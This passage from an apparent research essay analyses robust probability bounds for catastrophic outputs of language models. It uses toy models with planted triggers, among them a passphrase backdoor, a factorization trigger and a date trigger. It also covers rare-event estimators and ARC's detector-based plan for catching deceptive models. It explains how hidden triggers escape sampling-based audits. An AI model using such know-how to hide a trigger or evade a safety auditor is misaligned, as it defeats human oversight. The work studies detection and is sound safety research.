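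If Q lies within a radius D of P, then

Q(A) ≤ (e^D · p)^((α−1)/α).

By the same averaging argument as for f-divergences, the inputs in A contribute at least p · (Q(A)/p)^α = Q(A)^α · p^(1−α) to the sum. The other inputs' contribution is nonnegative and the whole sum is at most e^((α−1)D), so Q(A)^α · p^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D). Solving for Q(A) gives the bound.

At D = 0.1, the accident model's bound is √(1.105 × 10⁻⁹) = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for α = 2 and 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ for α = 10. It falls within the tolerance once α reaches about 3. Near α = 1, the formula greatly overestimates the risk because it drops the inputs outside A. At α = 1.1 it gives 15%, but the true worst case is at most 0.68%, the exact worst case for the Kullback–Leibler ball of the same radius, which contains the Rényi ball.

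Sources define the divergence differently. The formula above divides the logarithm by α − 1, but Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, divide it by α(α − 1), as do Dupuis and colleagues. Their divergence R_α is therefore D_α/α. If a source using their definition reports R₂ = 5 nats, the correct radius is D₂ = 10 nats, and the accident model's bound is √(e¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹) = 4.7 × 10⁻³. Using 5 by mistake would give 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, about twelve times too low.

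### Why the mean log ratio is not enough

Birrell and colleagues argue that a useful bound on a rare event needs control of all the moments of the log density ratio. The Kullback–Leibler divergence controls only the first, the mean. The Rényi divergence can be rewritten as

(α − 1) · D_α(Q‖P) = ln E_Q[exp((α − 1) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)))].

Expanding the exponential gives the mean of the log ratio, its mean square, its mean cube and so on, so a finite bound on the right-hand side limits them all together. For example, the worst distribution for the accident model in the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1 has a mean log ratio of only 0.1, but the mean of the ratio is about 0.0068 × 6.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 46,000. Its D₂ is therefore ln 46,000 ≈ 10.7, so a Rényi ball of order 2 contains this distribution only if the ball's radius is at least that large.

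Birrell and colleagues found that bounds based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence are tighter than Rényi bounds for typical events, but that Rényi bounds are tighter once an event is rare enough. They suggest computing both, which takes little computation, and using the smaller.

They also regard a plain cap as too restrictive for many problems, and give an example using the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, measured in charging cycles. The quantity of interest is the average of 1/T, where T is a lifetime, and it depends heavily on the few batteries that fail early. A gamma distribution fitted to the data gives an average of 0.00153. The data include little information about very short lifetimes, so the true density might fall off more slowly toward T = 0 than the fitted one does. In that case the density ratio grows without limit near zero and exceeds any finite cap.

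Birrell and colleagues therefore chose a family by specifying how quickly large density ratios become improbable under P. They used a power law, which permits the slower decay, and set its one free parameter from an estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.074. The upper bound on the average of 1/T is then 0.00194, about 27% above the fitted value. A similar family based on normal distributions gives a bound of 0.00198. The ordinary Kullback–Leibler bound does not apply because it requires a finite average of exp(c/T), and for this fit that average is infinite.

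A 27% increase is small enough to plan for, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Birrell and colleagues call this shape a modelling choice and treat each family as a stress test. Power-law decay is a reasonable guess for batteries because the fitted distribution follows a power law near zero. There is no obvious similar reason to assume it for prompts, which senders may have chosen to make a model fail.

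Rényi balls, like f-divergence balls, do not account for where in the input space a perturbation occurs. Birrell and colleagues point out that the divergence depends only on the distribution of the density ratio under P, so reflecting a perturbation from one tail of a symmetric distribution to the other does not change the divergence.

### A cap wide enough for the passphrase

Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 contains the passphrase. The smallest cap that allows this is 10⁻³/(1.05 × 10⁻⁹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹⁰, or about 10⁹¹. To meet the tolerance under that cap, a model needs

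p ≤ 10⁻⁶/(9.5 × 10⁹⁰) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁹⁷.

A catastrophic set may then have at most a thousandth of the nominal probability of a single slot string. The table compares this cap with the caps for attackers who draw a thousand or a million prompts.

| Model | K = 1,000 | K = 10⁶ | K = 9.5 × 10⁹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| Passphrase | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 10⁻³ |
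| Factorization | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰² | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹⁷ |

The bounds in the first two columns are sensible for an attacker who searches blindly. The accident model is just within the tolerance after a thousand random draws and far outside it after a million, while neither number of draws gives the attacker any real chance of finding the passphrase. In the last column the passphrase model fails, as it should. But the accident model now has a bound of 1, as would any model with p above about 10⁻⁹¹, and the factorization model still passes. Allowing one prompt in 1,000 to contain a factor of RSA-2048 would require a cap of about 9 × 10³⁰⁴, and both the accident and passphrase models would then have a bound of 1.

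The accident model's bound is worse here than the 1.4% it had in the smallest Kullback–Leibler ball containing the same attack. A cap of 10⁹¹ allows P restricted to any set with nominal probability above about 10⁻⁹¹, including the accident model's catastrophic set. The ball contains the passphrase attack because only a thousandth of the attack's prompts have the huge density ratio, but it excludes the distribution under which every prompt triggers the accident.

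Rényi balls of finite order make the requirement stricter, at least under the simple bound. For the smallest ball of order α that contains the passphrase attack, the bound on a model with nominal probability p is about 10⁻³ × (p/(1.05 × 10⁻⁹⁴))^((α−1)/α). At α = 2, p must be about a million times smaller than the passphrase model's, near 10⁻¹⁰⁰, to meet the tolerance. The required p rises toward 10⁻⁹⁷ as α grows.

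### Estimating the probabilities that a cap needs

The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of p used in it. Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate such probabilities for language models, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from eight distributions with independent tokens, such as hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model giving a particular token its highest next-token score. To obtain reference values, they ran each model on 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then selected 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

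Each estimation method had a budget of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once. Two methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution Q that favours the rare output, then weights each success by P(x)/Q(x) to correct for the difference. One chose the token at each position separately, according to the average gradient. The other was the adaptation of GCG, which changes one token at a time and can exploit interactions between tokens.

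The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, so they did not need to find a prompt that causes the event. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each ordinary prompt's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as though they were independent. This turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones, so 65,536 model calls could in principle produce about four billion.

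Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the simpler extrapolation method of fitting a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The simpler method barely improved on guessing a constant. Treating positions separately worked better on smaller models, and the GCG adaptation worked better on larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between tokens. They developed the methods on four distributions and found qualitatively the same results on four held-out ones. They acknowledge that the setting is still far from a deployed assistant, because real prompts don't consist of independent tokens and a developer could filter out a single forbidden token.

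Even a perfect score on this benchmark would support only a small cap K. If 10⁻⁹ is the smallest value of p that anyone has checked, the largest K compatible with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁹ = 1,000. That cap covers an attacker who tries a thousand random prompts.

The ranking of the methods is also less settled than it looks. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so before scoring they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment.

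*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, replaces this loss with a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In the paper, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu also introduce an estimator based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues had applied to image classifiers and other small networks. The new estimator works on a language model's activations. It starts with a population of activations from ordinary prompts and measures how far the target token's score falls short of the highest score. It discards the activations that fall furthest short, copies the survivors, moves the copies by small random steps that may not take them below the current threshold, and raises the threshold. It repeats this process until the target token has the highest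 score, then multiplies the survival rates from each round to get the estimate.

On the same benchmark, with roughly equal penalties for errors in either direction, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, QLD did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest events because they never found a prompt that produced the event.

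For a capped family, estimating p as zero is the most dangerous error. An overestimate makes the bound too cautious, but an estimate of zero makes the bound zero at every K, so a model whose trigger is hard to find would get the same result as the clean model. This favours methods that tend to overestimate, at least for a safety auditor. The importance samplers' zeros also show that gradient search, though better than blind sampling on average, still misses some targets entirely.

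Multilevel splitting looks like the most promising way to reach much smaller values because the compute it needs grows with the number of levels. If half the population survives at each level, reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 30 levels and reaching 10⁻⁹⁷ about 322. But errors multiply across levels. A consistent 5% error per level grows to a factor of 1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3 over 30 levels and 1.05³²² ≈ 7 million over 322. The method also needs a score that improves gradually as the event gets closer, and an exact passphrase check may not provide one.

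Parulekar and Liu state that their method estimates risk empirically and doesn't certify safety. The random steps follow a smooth distribution fitted to ordinary activations. This distribution may have the wrong tails, and the steps can reach activations that no actual prompt produces. The reference values are also noisy, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

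Work since July has moved to larger models, but it studies randomness in the model's output rather than in its input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often a model's randomly sampled output contains a rare failure. The method alters the model's weights until the failure becomes common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate the failure's probability under the original model. It was tested on more than 300 events in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and reached probabilities of 10⁻⁹. For the simplest type of event, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used for training. For events below 10⁻⁷ on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of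 about 16.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which explores outputs through small local changes. It produced no hits on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding isolated regions by local steps. A passphrase is an extreme case of an isolated region. Liu and colleagues guide their sampler with the model's internal representations and report better efficiency on small and modern large models. Neither method estimates p, the probability that a random prompt is catastrophic, which is the quantity a cap multiplies.

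Some tiny probabilities are easy to estimate without finding an example of the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given 256-bit output, but treating the hash as random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸. They see this as a reason to keep working on activation-based methods, even though importance sampling performed better in their comparison. An estimator that used the structure of the passphrase check in the same way could arrive at 10⁻⁹⁴ by counting the possible strings. It would first have to identify the check from the model's weights, and sampling could not confirm the answer, since seeing one such event would take around 10⁹⁴ model calls.

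## Mixtures that allow a small share of arbitrary or named attack inputs

An attacker who types the passphrase into every prompt exceeds any usable cap on the density ratio, but may send only a small share of all the prompts a deployed model receives. Mixture families limit this share. Some allow any attack inputs, so their worst case is almost the same for every model that has a catastrophic input. Others draw the attack inputs from a list of named attackers. The worst case can then differ between a planted trigger and a random defect, but only if some attacker on the list uses the trigger.

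### A share of arbitrary inputs

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the contamination model in 1964 to describe data in which some observations are corrupt. Applied to prompts, a share ε comes from an arbitrary distribution H and the rest comes from P:

U = {(1 − ε)P + εH : H is any distribution over inputs}.

Each member gives the catastrophic set A the probability (1 − ε)p + ε · H(A). If A has any members, H can put all its weight on one of them, which makes H(A) equal to 1. If A is empty, both terms are zero. Therefore

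R(U) = (1 − ε)p + ε if any catastrophic input exists, and 0 otherwise.

In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) prove the general version, in which the worst-case expected loss is (1 − ε) times the average loss under P plus ε times the highest possible loss.

Unlike the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square balls, this family covers triggers that P never produces. The model that misbehaves only on later dates has a worst-case catastrophe probability of zero over those balls, but ε over this family. The example prompts would not need their random slot and number with this family.

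With ε = 0.001, the accident model's worst case is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 = 0.001000000999. The worst cases for the passphrase and factorization models are 0.001 plus negligible amounts, so the three unsafe models differ by about one part in a million. The clean model's worst case is 0. Each unsafe model's worst case is about 1,000 times the tolerance, as it would be for any useful model with even one catastrophic input. The family is this severe because H can contain anything, including a prime factor of RSA-2048 that nobody is known to have.

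No choice of ε passes the accident model and fails the passphrase model, because the worst case rises with p. If ε is above the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a model passes only if A is empty, which is hard to verify. If ε is below the tolerance, a model passes whenever p is at most (10⁻⁶ − ε)/(1 − ε). At ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, for example, all four models pass.

It is also unclear how a developer would choose ε. At a billion prompts a day, ε = 0.001 allows a million attack prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer cannot learn the level of contamination in deployment from training data alone, so they treat ε as a robustness budget and tune it on validation data. Validation data would help with a secret trigger only if they contained the attack. Someone who has the trigger can also raise the share of attack prompts by sending more of them.

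Chen and colleagues studied problems with unbounded loss, where the worst case can be infinite. They therefore confine the contaminating inputs to a "bulk set", a region that holds most of the data distribution, and separately bound the contribution from outside it. A catastrophe loss never exceeds 1, so this problem doesn't arise, and using a bulk set would exclude the inputs that matter most. With three million calibration prompts and 95% confidence, their method can at best guarantee that the region outside the bulk set has probability below √(ln(40)/(6 × 10⁶)) ≈ 0.0008. Every catastrophic input of all three unsafe models could easily lie in a region with that probability.

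### Removing inputs, and total variation

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, name three standard contamination models: additive, subtractive and total variation. Huber's model is the additive one. Subtractive contamination removes a share ε of P and rescales the rest to give Q, so P = (1 − ε)Q + εH. Then Q(x) is at most P(x)/(1 − ε), which is the capped family with K = 1/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.001, K is about 1.001, so the accident model's bound rises only from 10⁻⁹ to about 1.001 × 10⁻⁹. Removing harmless prompts therefore raises the bound very little, and nearly all of the increase under the additive model comes from the prompts it adds.

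The total variation distance between Q and P is the largest difference between Q(B) and P(B) for any set of inputs B. Within a ball of radius ε, Q(A) is therefore at most p + ε. A member of the ball reaches this value by moving probability ε from harmless inputs to a catastrophic one. The robust catastrophe probability is

R(U) = min(1, p + ε) if any catastrophic input exists, and 0 otherwise.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann prove the result for general losses in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Chen and colleagues note that the total variation ball contains both the additive and the subtractive family with the same ε, but the extra distributions add almost nothing to the bound when catastrophe is rare. For the accident model, the total variation bound exceeds the contamination bound by εp = 10⁻¹².

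Some researchers use a restricted ball, whose distributions give zero probability to every input that has zero probability under P. According to the survey, the worst case over this ball can be strictly smaller than over the full ball. For the model triggered by a later date, the worst case is 0 over the restricted ball and ε over the full ball. A developer who relies on a total variation bound therefore needs to know which version the software computes.

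### Mixtures of named attackers

The contamination family fails to discriminate because it grants attackers every possible input. A developer could instead list particular sources of prompts, such as ordinary users, a jailbreak program or a red team (people hired to attack the model). Let Q₁, …, Qₙ be their input distributions. The family consists of all mixtures

w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ,

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Group distributionally robust optimization uses such families to keep a model from doing badly on a small group within its data.

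The probability of A under a mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities under the components, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A mixture that puts all its weight on the worst component reaches this bound, so R(U) is the largest Qᵢ(A). *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) makes the same observation for expected losses in general. If the named attackers together send at most a share ε of the prompts and the rest follow P, the worst case is (1 − ε)p + ε maxᵢ Qᵢ(A), assuming that maxᵢ Qᵢ(A) is at least p.

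This argument holds for a fixed model. During training, the model adapts to the mixture it is trained on, and the hardest mixture may combine many groups. *MixMax* (2024) shows that, for common losses and a sufficiently flexible model, training against a finite list of groups reduces to finding the mixture weights for which the best-fitting model has the highest loss.

Suppose the list has two components, P and a second distribution that differs from P only in the slot. The second fills the slot with a random choice from 1,000 leaked strings, one of which is the passphrase. The passphrase model then has a worst case of 10⁻³ and fails the test. The accident model ignores the slot, so its worst case stays at 10⁻⁹ and it passes. None of the earlier families could give the passphrase model a higher worst case than the accident model. The factorization model still passes, since neither component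 is likely to produce a factor of RSA-2048.

The improvement comes entirely from the leaked list. If the passphrase were not on it, the passphrase model would score about 10⁻⁹⁴, as it does under P. A developer who has the list could also try all 1,000 strings directly. Formal estimates become useful when a named attacker produces too many different prompts to run them all.

Named groups have been useful for more common failures. Chen and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and measured accuracy on 16 groups defined by the identity a comment mentions and by its label. Ordinary training reached 89.1% accuracy on average but only 2.2% on the worst group. Group distributionally robust optimization raised worst-group accuracy to 45.6% but lowered average accuracy to 77.0%. The paper's method, which adds Huber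 contamination to the group mixtures within a bulk set, improved on group distributionally robust optimization in both measures, with 51.6% accuracy on the worst group and 82.8% on average.

That combination suits classifiers whose errors are frequent and vary in size, but it works poorly for a catastrophe probability. Without the bulk set, contamination changes the worst case to (1 − ε) times the largest Qᵢ(A), plus ε. In the leaked-list example with ε = 0.001, the worst case is about 0.002 for the passphrase model and about 0.001 for the accident and factorization models. Contamination therefore puts the three models within a factor of two, although their worst cases previously differed by at least six orders of magnitude.

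### Replacing a list of attackers with one distribution

A long list of attackers seems to require a separate estimate for each one. A single estimate can cover them all if it uses the equal-weight mixture

m = (Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ)/n.

For any catastrophic set,

m(A) ≤ largest Qᵢ(A) ≤ n · m(A).

The left inequality holds because m(A) is the average of the components' probabilities, and an average never exceeds the largest value. The right inequality holds because n · m(A) is the sum of those probabilities, and a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them.

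With 1,000 attack generators and a mixture failure probability m(A) of 10⁻⁹, the worst generator's failure probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, so the model is within the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ against every generator. If m(A) were above 10⁻⁶, at least one generator would exceed the tolerance. For values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, m(A) alone doesn't determine whether any generator exceeds it.

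The mixture doesn't reduce the number of prompts that plain sampling needs. Testing 1,000 generators separately takes about three million prompts each, or three billion in total, and showing that m(A) is below 10⁻⁹ also takes about three billion. The mixture would help methods that can estimate a tiny probability without observing a failure, because one such estimate could cover more attackers than anyone could test one by one.

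The gap between the two ends can be very large. For example, a family could have one attacker for each of the n ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible strings, who types that string into the slot and draws the rest of the prompt from P. The equal-weight mixture of these attackers is P itself, so m(A) = p. For the passphrase model, one attacker always succeeds and the others always fail, so the largest Qᵢ(A) is 1, which equals the upper end, n · p. For the accident model, every attacker succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹, so the largest Qᵢ(A) equals p, and the upper end of 9.5 × 10⁸⁴ gives no information. The largest Qᵢ(A) separates the two models correctly, but an estimate of p does not, because p doesn't show whether the failures are spread over all the attackers or belong to a single one.

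If the attackers may fix both the slot and the number, one of them always triggers the factorization model too. The table compares this family with contamination and with the leaked list.

| Model | Contamination, ε = 0.001 | Mixtures of P and the leaked list | Mixtures over every fixed slot and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 1.000001 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Passphrase | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1 |
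| Factorization | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1 |

In the last column, both models with planted triggers fail and the other two pass, as they should when nobody searches for accidental failures. We get this result because we placed the triggers in the slot and the number and then let attackers choose only those parts. In a real prompt, nobody knows which part holds the trigger, and attackers can also write the text. One of them can then type a passage that causes the accident, which raises the accident model's value to 1 as well. It would also be impossible to compute the column for an unfamiliar model by trying every attacker.

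### Attackers with a short description

The same inequality covers attackers that nobody has listed. Fix a programming language and a time limit, and consider every program of L bits that produces a prompt, possibly using random numbers. There are at most 2ᴸ such programs. Let m be the distribution that results from choosing an L-bit string uniformly, running it as a program, and substituting a draw from P if it doesn't work. Every attacker Q that some L-bit program can imitate then satisfies

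Q(A) ≤ 2ᴸ · m(A).

Each additional bit doubles the factor. To keep all these attackers within the tolerance, m(A) must be at most 10⁻⁶/2ᴸ.

Writing out the passphrase takes 20 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 312.2 bits, so 313 bits are enough if we ignore the fixed overhead of the instructions that insert it into the slot. The developer need not know the passphrase, because m gives every program the same weight. A prime factor of RSA-2048 fits in 1,024 bits, and m includes the program that prints it even though nobody knows which program that is. This gives m an advantage over a list of known attacks.

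The drawback is the size of the factor, which requires m(A) to be below 10⁻⁶/2³¹³ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ at 313 bits and below 5.6 × 10⁻³¹⁵ at 1,024 bits. The class also includes attacks on the accident model. A budget of 1,024 bits can encode any 65 tokens, and more if the text is ordinary enough to compress. If one of the passages that cause the accident fits in that budget, some attacker in the class always triggers it, and the worst case is 1 for the accident, passphrase and factorization models.

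Unequal weights can give short attacks a smaller factor. If attacker i has weight wᵢ in the mixture, that attacker's factor is 1/wᵢ instead of n. A developer can give each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and the weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. A 50-bit program then has a factor of 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵, even though the same mixture covers attacks of any length. The passphrase still has a factor of about 10⁹⁴, because a random string has no description shorter than itself.

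### How wide is "wide enough"?

Let W be ARC's proposed "wide enough" distribution, which gives every possible deployment input some positive probability. W(A) is positive exactly when a catastrophic input exists, so if we knew W(A) exactly, any positive probabilities would be enough. In practice we have to estimate W(A), so the size of the probabilities matters. If a model fails on only one prompt x, then W(A) = W(x), and the estimate must distinguish W(x) from zero.

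The definition of "wide enough" therefore needs a number, K. W is wide enough for a class of attackers, with factor K, if the capped family around W with that K contains every attacker in the class. Passing the test then requires W(A) ≤ 10⁻⁶/K. The equal-weight mixture achieves K = n for n named attackers, and the program mixture achieves K = 2ᴸ for attackers describable in L bits.

ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs as one way to widen a distribution. Suppose the noise replaces each token, with probability 0.1, by a random token from the vocabulary of 50,000. If a training passage differs from a 20-token trigger in two places, the noise turns it into the trigger with probability (0.1/50,000)² × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻¹³. If all 20 tokens differ, the probability is (0.1/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁴. Moderate noise is therefore far more likely to produce a trigger that resembles ordinary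 text than one that is a random string.

With enough noise, W becomes the uniform distribution over inputs, which ARC notes is guaranteed to include any catastrophic inputs that exist. Sampling from it would very rarely produce them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 1,000-token prompt has probability 50,000⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹, and nearly all the other prompts are gibberish. ARC cautions that catastrophic inputs found this way might be highly unrealistic and make up only a small fraction of those a deployed model is likely to encounter. ARC still thinks that reducing catastrophes on random inputs might make them less likely in practice. That could be true of a general tendency to misbehave, but there is little reason to expect it when only one exact string triggers the behavior.

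Gibberish also causes false positives. If a harmless model produces a flagged output on one in a trillion random prompts, its W(A) is 10⁻¹², far more than a model with a single real trigger would have. In a footnote to their proposal, Wu and Hilton accept that preventing false positives would take a "very demanding definition of catastrophe", one that a model could not meet by accident. ARC plans to use a weaker AI system as the detector, which adds another source of error because that system may wrongly flag some harmless actions. ARC concedes that if such actions are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimates can't separate deceptive models from benign ones.

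K determines how demanding the definition must be. ARC illustrates its estimation methods with a detector that flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 directions at once. If these 20 conditions are independent and each holds with probability 1/100, an accidental alarm has probability 10⁻⁴⁰. If a benign model has this alarm rate under the program mixture, it stays within the tolerance for attackers of up to 112 bits (about seven random tokens), since 2¹¹² × 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷. Covering the 20-token passphrase would take 51 such conditions, and the factor of RSA-2048 would take 158.

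A stricter definition lets more real catastrophes through, because a harmful action that meets 50 of the 51 conditions raises no alarm. ARC argues that a suitable definition exists because catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to perform by accident, so deceptive systems, which choose them deliberately, will perform them far more often than benign ones. This is plausible for an elaborate plan such as building a doomsday device, but weaker for a short harmful output, which a confused model might produce in response to gibberish. The argument also depends on an extremely low accidental rate, which with 51 conditions would be 10⁻¹⁰², far below any probability that Wu and Hilton could check.

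## Families defined by edit distance or by averages, which reach inputs never sampled

Transport families, like contamination families, include inputs that P never produces, but they don't allow arbitrary attack prompts. Each distribution in a transport family is made by altering nominal prompts, with a limit on the average amount of alteration, so a model's worst case depends on how far nominal prompts are from its catastrophic set. Fixing only the mean and covariance of the input distribution also gives a family that includes unsampled inputs. Researchers have combined this kind of family with formal verification, but only for very small networks.

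### Moving probability at a limited cost

Let c(x, y) be the cost of changing input x into input y, which is zero only if the two are the same. A transport plan draws X from P and changes it, possibly at random, into Y. If Y has the distribution Q, the plan moves P to Q, and its cost is the average of c(X, Y). The transport cost from P to Q is the lowest cost of any such plan, and the family is

U = {Q : transport cost from P to Q ≤ δ}.

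When c is a distance, the transport cost is the Wasserstein distance. If c equals 1 for every change, however large, the family is the total variation ball of radius δ.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, adopted these families because the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite between two distributions whose samples look the same with high probability. To study the probability that an insurer is ruined, for example, they replace the insurer's real reserves with a mathematically convenient random path, and the density ratio between the two may not be well defined.

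They also point out that any plan, even a suboptimal one, gives a valid upper limit on the transport cost. A developer can therefore set the budget δ by describing an attack as a plan. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the passphrase, as before, the attacker can produce this distribution by overwriting the 20-token slot in one of every 1,000 nominal prompts. This changes at most 20/1,000 = 0.02 tokens per prompt on average, so a budget of 0.02 includes the attack, whereas a cap on the density ratio had to be about 10⁹¹ to do so.

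### The worst case as an enlarged event

Write c(x, A) for the lowest cost of changing x into some catastrophic input. Blanchet and Murthy proved that, if A is closed and has any members,

R(U) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E_P[max(0, 1 − λ·c(X, A))] }.

The right side involves only the nominal distribution and a single unknown λ. Half of the proof is short. For any inputs x and y and any λ ≥ 0,

(1 if y is in A, otherwise 0) ≤ λ·c(x, y) + max(0, 1 − λ·c(x, A)).

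If y is outside A, the left side is 0, so the inequality holds. If y is in A, then c(x, y) is at least c(x, A), so the right side is at least 1. Averaging over a plan with transport cost at most δ gives Q(A) ≤ λδ + E_P[max(0, 1 − λ·c(X, A))], so every λ gives a valid upper bound. The harder half of the proof shows that the best λ gives the exact worst case.

An attacker with a fixed budget does best by changing the cheapest prompts first, meaning those closest to A, and stopping when the money runs out. Let u be the cost of the last prompts the attacker can afford, which is 1/λ for the best λ. Every prompt within u of the catastrophic set ends up inside it, and the others stay where they are, so

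R(U) = P(c(X, A) ≤ u).

The worst-case probability of A is the nominal probability of an enlarged event that contains every input close enough to A. This enlarged event can be fairly common even if A has nominal probability zero. When inputs are made of tokens, many prompts can lie at exactly the cutoff distance u from A, and the budget may not be enough to change them all. Blanchet and Murthy show that the attacker should then change a random share of them, so R(U) falls between P(c(X, A) < u) and P(c(X, A) ≤ u).

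### Counting changed tokens

Suppose edit distance is the number of tokens replaced, and the family allows an average of 0.02 replacements per prompt. Nearly every nominal prompt needs all 20 slot tokens replaced to contain the passphrase, so the worst case for the passphrase model is about 0.02/20 = 0.001. The formula with λ = 1/20 gives the exact value. Its first term is 0.001, and its second is the average number of slot tokens that already match the passphrase, divided by 20. Each of the 20 tokens matches with probability 1/50,000, so the second term is 0.0004/20 = 0.00002, and R(U) = 0.00102. If P instead filled the slot with words that never match the passphrase, the trigger would have zero nominal probability, but the worst case would still be 0.001.

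The prime factors of RSA-2048 have 309 digits each, assuming as before that both fit in 1,024 bits. If a token holds three digits, a factor takes 103 tokens, and the factorization model's worst case is about 0.02/103 ≈ 0.0002. Some random numbers share a few digit groups with a factor, but this barely changes the result.

The accident model's worst case depends on how many changes it takes to turn typical text into a passage that makes the model fail, which p doesn't measure. If every prompt needs five changes, the worst case is 0.02/5 = 0.004, and if every prompt needs fifty, it is 0.0004. The model that misbehaves only on later dates has a worst case of 0.02 if changing the year takes one token.

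A developer could also limit each prompt to k changes. The worst case is then P(c(X, A) ≤ k), the nominal probability that a prompt is within k changes of A. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the dual formula to families with several budgets and allows infinite transport costs. A developer could therefore combine a limit per prompt with a limit on the average by assigning infinite transport cost to more than k changes in a prompt. The table shows the two limits separately.

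| Model | Changes needed | Average of 0.02 changes per prompt | At most 10 changes in any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no number suffices | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 5 (assumed) | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| Passphrase | 20 | 1.02 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Factorization | about 103 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻²⁶⁰ |
| Later date | 1 (assumed) | 2 × 10⁻² | 1 |

With the average budget, the clean model passes and the others fail, but a useful model would fail too. If no prompt is longer than L tokens, replacing a whole prompt takes at most L changes, so the attacker can replace a share δ/L of the prompts with a catastrophic one, however far it is from them. For L = 1,000, that share is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 20 times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance at this budget, a model would need nearly all prompts to be at least 0.02/10⁻⁶ = 20,000 changes away from any catastrophe.

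A smaller budget lets some unsafe models pass, especially those with long triggers. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a model passes if nearly all prompts are at least ten changes from a catastrophic input. The passphrase model then passes with a worst case of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, while a model that anyone can jailbreak by changing two tokens fails with 5 × 10⁻⁶. Similarly, in the last column of the table, both models with planted triggers pass easily and the accident model fails.

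This ranking makes some sense for attackers who have to search for the trigger, because there are far more 20-token strings than two-token strings. But it makes little sense for someone who already has the trigger, since pasting 20 tokens is no harder than typing two. The developer could adjust the distance to reflect what attackers know, for example by counting the pasting of any leaked string as one edit, but that again requires a list of the strings attackers have.

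### The distance to an unknown set

Evaluating the formula for a real model requires c(X, A), the distance from each sampled prompt to the catastrophic set, which nobody has mapped. Finding this distance for one prompt means finding the smallest successful attack on it. A 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of positions, and each token has 49,999 possible replacements, so there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to change just two tokens.

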